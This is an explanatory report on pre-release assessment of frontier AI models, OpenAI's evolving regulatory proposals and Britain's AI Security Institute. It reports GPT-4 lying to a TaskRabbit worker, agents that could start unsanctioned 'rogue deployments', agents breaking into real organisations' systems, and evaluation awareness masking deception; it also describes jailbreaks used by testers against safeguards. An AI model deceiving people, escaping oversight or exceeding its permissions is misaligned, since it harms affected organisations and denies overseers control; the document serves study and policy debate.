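# Cooperation between AI laboratories on security, and mandatory assessment of powerful AI systems before release

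## What it means to assess an AI system before release

A pre-deployment assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of a model, its safeguards and its developer's security, completed before anyone decides to deploy the model. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The practice is young. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts look for failures. It then judged for itself whether the results were good enough, as laboratories mostly could at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Companies have since called for independent assessments and more government oversight. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies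 that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

### From training to release

Heron is an imaginary frontier model that its developer has just finished training. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run Heron. The developer also has checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from earlier in training, so testers could have started earlier on unfinished versions. An assessment at this stage would take place before anyone had used Heron for real work.

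Next, the developer's own staff start to use the system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The stage lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

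The version of Heron that staff use may differ considerably from the one customers will get. Companies often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can be allowed to read the company's private code, write experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot is allowed to do. An assessment could take place before internal use begins, but it would need repeating because staff can keep adjusting an internal system without the numbered releases that mark changes in a public product.

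In the next stage, limited access, the developer lets selected customers or partners use the system, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public will face. Outside testers often test the system around this time, shortly before launch. An assessment at this stage can still delay the wider release.

A company that releases a model to the public usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor use, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Even a model kept on the company's servers changes after testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing users between models can change the risk while the weights stay the same. They want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer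 hold, and they want new reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

### What the examiners look at

Examiners first test what Heron can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network or give a novice real help with a biological weapon. They also look at what it tends to do without anyone asking, such as deceiving its users. If Heron has no dangerous abilities, the rest of the assessment can be fairly light.

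If a system has dangerous capabilities, developers must rely on safeguards to limit harm. These include training the system to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and restricting access. Examiners want to know how much effort it takes to get past them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers respond by layering safeguards, so that if one fails, others are still in place.

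Filters and monitoring only work while the model runs on the developer's servers. Someone who steals Heron's weights can run it without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues explain that a good audit result for a company's public product can therefore mislead, because the product may have good access controls while the weights sit in a poorly guarded internal system. They count at least two frontier companies that have lost AI research secrets to theft. So an assessment also has to cover how well the developer protects the weights.

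An assessment also has to cover how well the developer contains the model. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", METR's term for groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments highly robust against security measures, but it expected that to change within months.

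Safety and security have separate meanings here. Safety means avoiding harm from a model's behaviour or from its misuse. It would be a safety failure if Heron talked a distressed user into self-harm. Security means protecting against theft, intrusion and attack, including attacks that the model carries out. A foreign intelligence service copying the weights would be a security failure. One event can be a failure of both, as when AI agents under test in 2026 broke into the systems of real organisations.

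### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit, safety case, licence

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One example is giving Heron a hundred hacking exercises and counting how many it solves.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. For example, OpenAI's outside experts probed GPT-4 for ways it might help someone produce a pathogen.

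In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of frontier AI, and place it at the most limited of the four levels they propose.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Heron's developer might argue that staff can safely use the model on internal code because monitoring would catch any sabotage. As evidence, it might attach the results of trials in which testers planted sabotage for the monitors to find.

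A licence is permission from an authority that the law requires before a product can be sold. New medicines in the United States need this kind of approval. The requirement followed the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed over 100 people.

Only the licence requirement can block a release by itself. Evaluators may find that Heron writes working malware, and auditors may find that its developer ignored its own policy, but the developer can still launch it unless someone who has the power to stop the launch uses it.

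### How far in the testers get

Researchers describe an assessor's access to an AI system with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box access (a partial view of the inner workings) and white-box access (a full view, including the weights). It adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documents, source code and training data.

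A tester who can only query a system can show that a failure exists. If Heron produces a working exploit, that proves it can, regardless of what the company has written about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. Showing that a failure does not exist is much harder. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover the huge range of possible inputs, so the result depends on the tester's skill in choosing queries. A refusal is also ambiguous, since Heron may be unable to help or may only be declining to. Outside investigators often have only this kind of access after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box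 Access* (2026) gives the external regulator as the typical case of someone who sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour unless the model's holder cooperates.

Testing a version without safeguards removes much of that ambiguity. The tester gets a helpful-only Heron with the filters off and can measure something closer to the upper limit of its abilities, which is what matters if an attacker later gets past the safeguards or steals the weights. Comparing it with the ordinary version also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the tester sees only inputs and outputs, so the label "black-box" alone is not much help in judging how good a test was.

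Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who can read those steps can better tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, refusing, or deliberately underperforming. They can also look for signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Apollo Research, which tests models, raised the concern that evaluation awareness may have affected the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

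Still deeper access gives testers the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, its internal activations and its weights. They can use the probabilities to estimate how often a rare answer would occur without asking the same question thousands of times. If they can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own data, they can find out whether a little extra training brings out an ability that ordinary questioning missed. Training records let them infer what the model is likely to have learned, for example from the share of the data on subjects with both peaceful and military uses.

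Access this deep creates security risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that white-box access might in the worst case let someone reconstruct its weights. They think the danger is manageable if testers work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Even complete access to a model does not show an assessor how the company behaves, including whether anyone acts on monitoring alerts, who approved the last release, and what they knew. Assessors need documents and conversations with staff to find this out. Brundage and colleagues include records of decisions and interviews across several departments at their second level of assurance, so that auditors can compare practice with policy. Audits at their two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely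 to catch deliberate deception. The two upper levels are meant to catch deception, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider them feasible yet.

A company and its assessors negotiate how much access the assessors get. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In October METR described a demanding version of that standard, which included access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. In November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR and two research companies, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had promised them checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the responsible researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. Critics said this fell well short of employee-like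 access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set METR's standard beside a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees matter to an assessor because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance.

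Lack of time limits testers as much as any technical barrier. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who doubt that testers can do much more in that time than find obvious weaknesses. Testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version released differs from the one tested.

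### Why the date of the check matters

A company that sells access to Heron from its own servers can switch it off when something goes wrong, but not once it has published the weights. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes how quickly copies spread and how little expertise it takes to alter them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed. A check after publication can warn people, but it cannot get the weights back. Testers also have to assume that somebody will strip out the safeguards, so being able to fine-tune these models is especially useful to them. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in late 2025 that models with published weights trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, which leaves little time between an ability first appearing and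 its becoming available in a model nobody can withdraw.

A check before public release may come too late, because companies can use a model internally first. During that time, thieves can steal its weights, and an agent with wide permissions can do damage. Kwon and Casper trace the gap in the rules on internal use to product law, in which obligations begin when a product reaches the market. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins. Outsiders know little about how AI companies use their own models, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant lack of information throughout. METR responded by tying its early-2026 exercise to companies and a four-week period rather than to a product launch.

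### Five questions

Two assessments with the same name can differ in nearly every important respect, including who does the testing, what access the testers have, who pays, who can block a release, and what happens afterwards.

The tester may be the developer, a rival company, a private organisation or a government. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments have trouble hiring and keeping the specialists needed. Assessments also differ in which version of the model the tester can examine, which records they can read, which people they can talk to and how many days they have.

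An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. It also needs them to invite it back. METR was frank about this in its report on the four companies, where it said that it had been slow to contest redactions and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

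The companies being examined held the blocking powers in that exercise. None could veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its confidential information.

The terms that the parties settle before an assessment begins largely determine what happens after it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is unusually explicit, judging by the passages that the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so.

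## OpenAI's 2023 call for required safety evaluations, and its position since

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* on 5 April 2023, three weeks after releasing GPT-4. At the end of March, Elon Musk and a group of AI experts had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of advanced models, as Vox reported in *How to test what an AI model can — and shouldn't — do*. OpenAI did not mention the letter. It wrote that "powerful AI systems should be subject to rigorous safety evaluations" and that regulation was needed to ensure companies adopted such practices, because without effective governance around the world somebody might cut corners to get ahead.

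A law that made companies test their own models and file the results would satisfy those two sentences, and so would one that gave a government agency a veto over every release. OpenAI did not name an assessor or a standard, or say what should happen to a model that failed. It also mentioned only safety evaluations, so nobody would have had to check how well a developer guarded its model weights, or whether it could contain a model that tried to break into other systems.

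OpenAI had gone further in February, with two proposals that are not in the April post. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that there should be public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or decide that a model is safe to release.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI offered its own work on GPT-4 as an example. After training the model, the company spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it to the public. During that time, according to Altman (2023) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI ran its own evaluations while outside experts looked for invented facts, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help spread weapons. The company had already reduced the amount of erotic text in the training data. It then had people rate the model's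 answers, used the ratings to train it further, and taught it to refuse harmful requests. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

The Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, made what Altman called a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's ability to act on its own. In the best-known trial, which Vox described, testers wanted to see whether the model could hire a person on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The testers passed the model's messages to a real worker, who asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, though nobody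 had instructed it to lie.

The trial revealed a behaviour that nobody had asked for, which is a good reason to run such tests. But no outside rule governed what OpenAI did with the finding. The closest was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American federal standards agency, had published in January 2023. Companies that followed it decided for themselves how much risk to accept. In May, two months after GPT-4's release, Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was still researching how to apply the framework to models like its own.

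### What a laboratory cannot learn before release

OpenAI also wrote in the April post that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. It therefore considered learning from real use a critical part of making systems safer, and planned to release each one cautiously to a steadily growing group of people. This limit might seem to weaken the case for requiring laboratory tests by law.

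For many harms, the two claims are reasonably compatible. Suppose fraudsters find a way to use a chatbot that no tester anticipated. The company notices the pattern, blocks the accounts and adjusts its filters, and the damage stays small. Testing before release is for dangers people can already identify, such as help with a biological weapon. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes assessing its systems both before and after deployment.

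They fit much less well when the first serious misuse does irreversible damage. Learning from use also doesn't help much once a developer has published a model's weights. OpenAI's 2023 argument relied on keeping its best models on its own servers, where it could monitor their use and intervene.

If developers learn most about their systems from real use, compulsory testing before release delays that learning. OpenAI itself raised this concern in June 2026, when it asked lawmakers to make sure that compulsory evaluations would not discourage gradual release.

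### From a licence to an evaluation without a veto

Altman's testimony gave some details that the April post had left out. He told the senators that companies working on the most powerful models should have to test them internally and externally before release, and should publish the results. To ensure this, he said, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Licensing is potentially much stronger than registration, because an authority can refuse a licence, whereas registration may only mean telling the authority that the model exists. Altman did not choose between the two or say where the threshold should lie.

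A few days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed the strongest powers of any document in this series. OpenAI thought that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. But OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for models below a significant threshold, and it considered the risks of the systems of the day comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposed rules would therefore probably not have applied to GPT-4.

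In November 2025 OpenAI again recommended testing before deployment and shared safety principles for the leading laboratories, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. A detailed plan for American law followed on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines that plan provision by provision.

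The plan gave the main responsibility to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, covering what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. CAISI could recommend changes, but OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline fixed by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

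OpenAI also proposed several requirements that were missing from its 2023 call. Large developers would have to protect unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, report serious incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how companies use their most capable models internally, which an evaluation tied to public release would miss. The assessors would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

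Khan's main objection is that the compulsory evaluation is close to advice without the power to withhold permission. She accepts that publicity and liability for severe harm may together be enough for most purposes, but she worries about rare catastrophes, which suing a company afterwards cannot undo. She also grants that OpenAI had a respectable reason for the design, which was to avoid letting a single government censor decide what a company could offer its customers.

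Khan's point about the deadline is harder to answer, because CAISI is more likely to run late when it is busy, so the check would be weakest when many powerful models arrived at once. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects the cost of scarce experts to limit CAISI more than the cost of computing. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Under OpenAI's proposal, the duty to undergo evaluation would also begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, so underfunding CAISI could keep the requirement from ever taking effect.

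Khan found a similar timing problem in OpenAI's wish for federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, on the condition that a federal framework was in place. Congress can abolish a state rule in a day, but the methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control do not yet exist. CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it was measuring, and Khan pointed out that whoever defines the measure defines what counts as dangerous. She also asked why OpenAI wanted a new industry of private assessors, paid by the companies they assess, when there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government could examine them directly.

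The newsletter writer Zvi was more favourable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, strongly agreeing with concentrating responsibility in CAISI and preventing power from building up in the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a rival one that would let the government block a release.

### Mandatory rules and voluntary standards

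OpenAI's position on state AI regulation shifted over the summer of 2026. In July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states should adopt a short list of common rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits. He warned them against adding more, and said that highly technical reviews were better left to federal experts. In September, Lehane endorsed four further California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

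The same September post was OpenAI's clearest call for a law. Lehane wrote that the United States needs mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, and he wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The rules would apply to the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups. He also asked that laboratories be required to warn any organisation whose security a model had breached during development or testing. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents was an obvious reason for this request, which brought OpenAI's proposals closer to covering the containment of models. He referred readers to the June plan for the content of the federal rules, and under that plan the evaluator could not stop a release.

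Lehane said that industry standards would complement mandatory rules, not replace them. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the body as self-regulatory. On 21 September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed that the United States lead a worldwide effort. Under the proposal, national AI safety institutes would agree on how to measure capabilities and progress towards self-improvement, and on how to grade the severity of incidents. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reported that OpenAI feared people might otherwise lose practical control over AI development.

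These standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. This is compatible with what Lehane had written twelve days earlier. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) explained that each country would decide whether and how to write the standards into its own law, so Congress could still make testing compulsory. Neither proposal included the licence that Altman had asked the Senate to consider in 2023.

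### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits for when to stop, based partly on a single number.

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen in training. Suppose a test text has only two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Multiply these to get 1/16, take the square root to get 1/4, and take the reciprocal to get a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. For a text of a thousand tokens, the method is the same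 but uses the thousandth root.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example would score about 1.39 and 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He does not say which logarithm he uses, but if it is the natural one, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored about 0.76.

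Pachocki argues that most of a model's new abilities come from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that later training mainly draws them out. Developers track progress in pretraining by perplexity, but nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further transformative abilities between perplexity scores of 0.70 and 0.68, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also thinks that AI could start producing many improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for methods of monitoring models to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes beyond it.

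In 2023 OpenAI argued that because laboratory testing has limits, it should release models gradually and learn from their use. Pachocki starts from a similar lack of knowledge but concludes that developers should at some point stop until they understand more.

Pachocki acknowledges a serious gap in the measure. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out how much this matters in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have let GPT-5.2 through. A company that reached a limit could also keep making its model more capable by other means. OpenAI proposes using perplexity together with other evaluations, which brings back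 some of the difficulty of choosing tests.

Comparing companies is also hard. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity can help compare models that share a test text and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot normally use. Microsoft used it with OpenAI's permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case and suggested that laboratories might need a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Pachocki warns that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in ability, so an improvement of a given size would not represent the same gain in ability from one year to the next.

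Still, perplexity may be a more useful measure than the amount of computing used in training. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A cap on computing would miss those gains, many of which would show up in perplexity. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around and hoped that other companies would publish their figures.

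### Limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would apply them even to a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals reliably match people's, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This goes much further than OpenAI's position in April 2023, when it asked only that powerful systems undergo evaluation.

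The second principle is closer to a pre-deployment assessment. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. Perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, would help mark the thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Altman and Brockman chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explained that this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

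A company would therefore have to show that it can still monitor what its model is doing, even as monitoring becomes difficult. Pachocki also expects evaluation awareness to increase in models near the next threshold. He suggests that going further might require a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Neither he nor the later essay defines how well it would have to work.

The essay gives no number for the first threshold, names no enforcer and does not propose a law. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also noted that Pachocki set no first limit or date. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Leaving out the number is partly excusable, since a limit of 0.70 means little until companies agree on a common test.

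The lack of an enforcer is a bigger problem, because OpenAI has complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rival could accept the principles but interpret "sufficient safeguards" loosely, and OpenAI would know no more than before. Under the June plan, an evaluator could examine such a company but only recommend changes, which the company could reject.

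## British calls for AI companies to cooperate, and testing by agreement

Britain already has a state evaluator similar to the one OpenAI proposed for the United States in June 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and tells developers what it finds, but it cannot stop a launch. It also cannot demand access to a model, because companies provide access under voluntary agreements. Much therefore depends on what British ministers ask of the companies and what the companies are willing to give.

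### What ministers asked for

On 24 May 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI called for required safety evaluations, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary steps the laboratories were considering, according to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding, but did not promise to submit any model for testing.

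Testing followed anyway through AISI, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces to that meeting. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he later said in an interview for a New York Times profile of the institute, which The Indian Express also published as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

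At the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the frontier laboratories, "We want you to work with us directly" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). He asked them to help the government develop AI that could find and repair flaws in the country's most critical networks faster than people can, and said that buying ready-made products would not be enough. The speech became known as a "call to action", a phrase from the press release that the UK Government issued the same day.

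Jarvis was asking for help in defending networks, and a laboratory could do everything he asked without giving AISI access to an unreleased model. He also invited ordinary businesses to sign a pledge to make cyber security a responsibility of their boards, join a free early-warning service and require a basic security certificate from their suppliers. A week earlier, he and the technology secretary had written to business leaders about the same threat in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

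By October, two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026). This defensive work is useful, but it does not show whether the models themselves are safe to release.

Narayan came closer to addressing that question in a speech at Imperial College London on the same day, 12 October 2026. He told developers to listen when their own scientists warned of severe dangers and to investigate unexpected behaviour. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted him as saying, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He left the companies to judge whether their control was adequate.

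*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) opens with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833, at first with just four inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but the state had no means of enforcing them. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI has the opposite problem, because it employs more than 100 technical specialists but has no law on testing frontier models to enforce.

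Ministers said much less about cooperation between the laboratories, such as warning a rival about an attack or a newly discovered weakness. The 2023 statement mentioned "joint action", but the chief executives' commitment was to work with the British government.

### How AISI examines a model

In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its remit to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the announcement quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Its remit still included loss of control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

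The institute is well funded by the standards of its field. The Indian Express put its government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, and its staff at roughly 100, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million a year, not far below the $100 million that a draft House bill implied for CAISI. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it examines, but it does need access to their models.

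Once a developer grants access, AISI's red team attacks the model's safeguards and sends the results to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. A New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but gave them a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts.

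In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described a longer collaboration of this kind with AISI and CAISI. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, summarised what the companies reported on 6 October. OpenAI had given AISI versions of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, with the usual refusals removed. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the monitor that checks for dangerous requests. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters in response.

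CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic had both institutes test successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of its Claude models. The testers got past them with coded text, instructions hidden in other material, and universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Some of these findings led Anthropic to change the system's design.

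With this depth of access, testers could see the classifiers' signals in real time, so when an attack failed they could better tell which layer had stopped it. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, but they had little reason to invent a dozen vulnerabilities in their own safeguards, so the findings are more credible than their assurance that the repairs worked.

Checking repairs to a model's safeguards takes time, and AISI cannot make a developer wait. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had to rely on its word, even though a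 capable government tester was already working on the model.

AISI publishes research, but it also works with Britain's national security agencies and keeps some of its findings confidential. Some findings, such as a reliable way of getting an anthrax recipe, would be dangerous to publish, but the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how often AISI's findings change a release. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting with AISI in July and had received confirmation only that week.

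### Washington asks to go first

In early August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In April AISI had been the only government organisation outside America to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had seen both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

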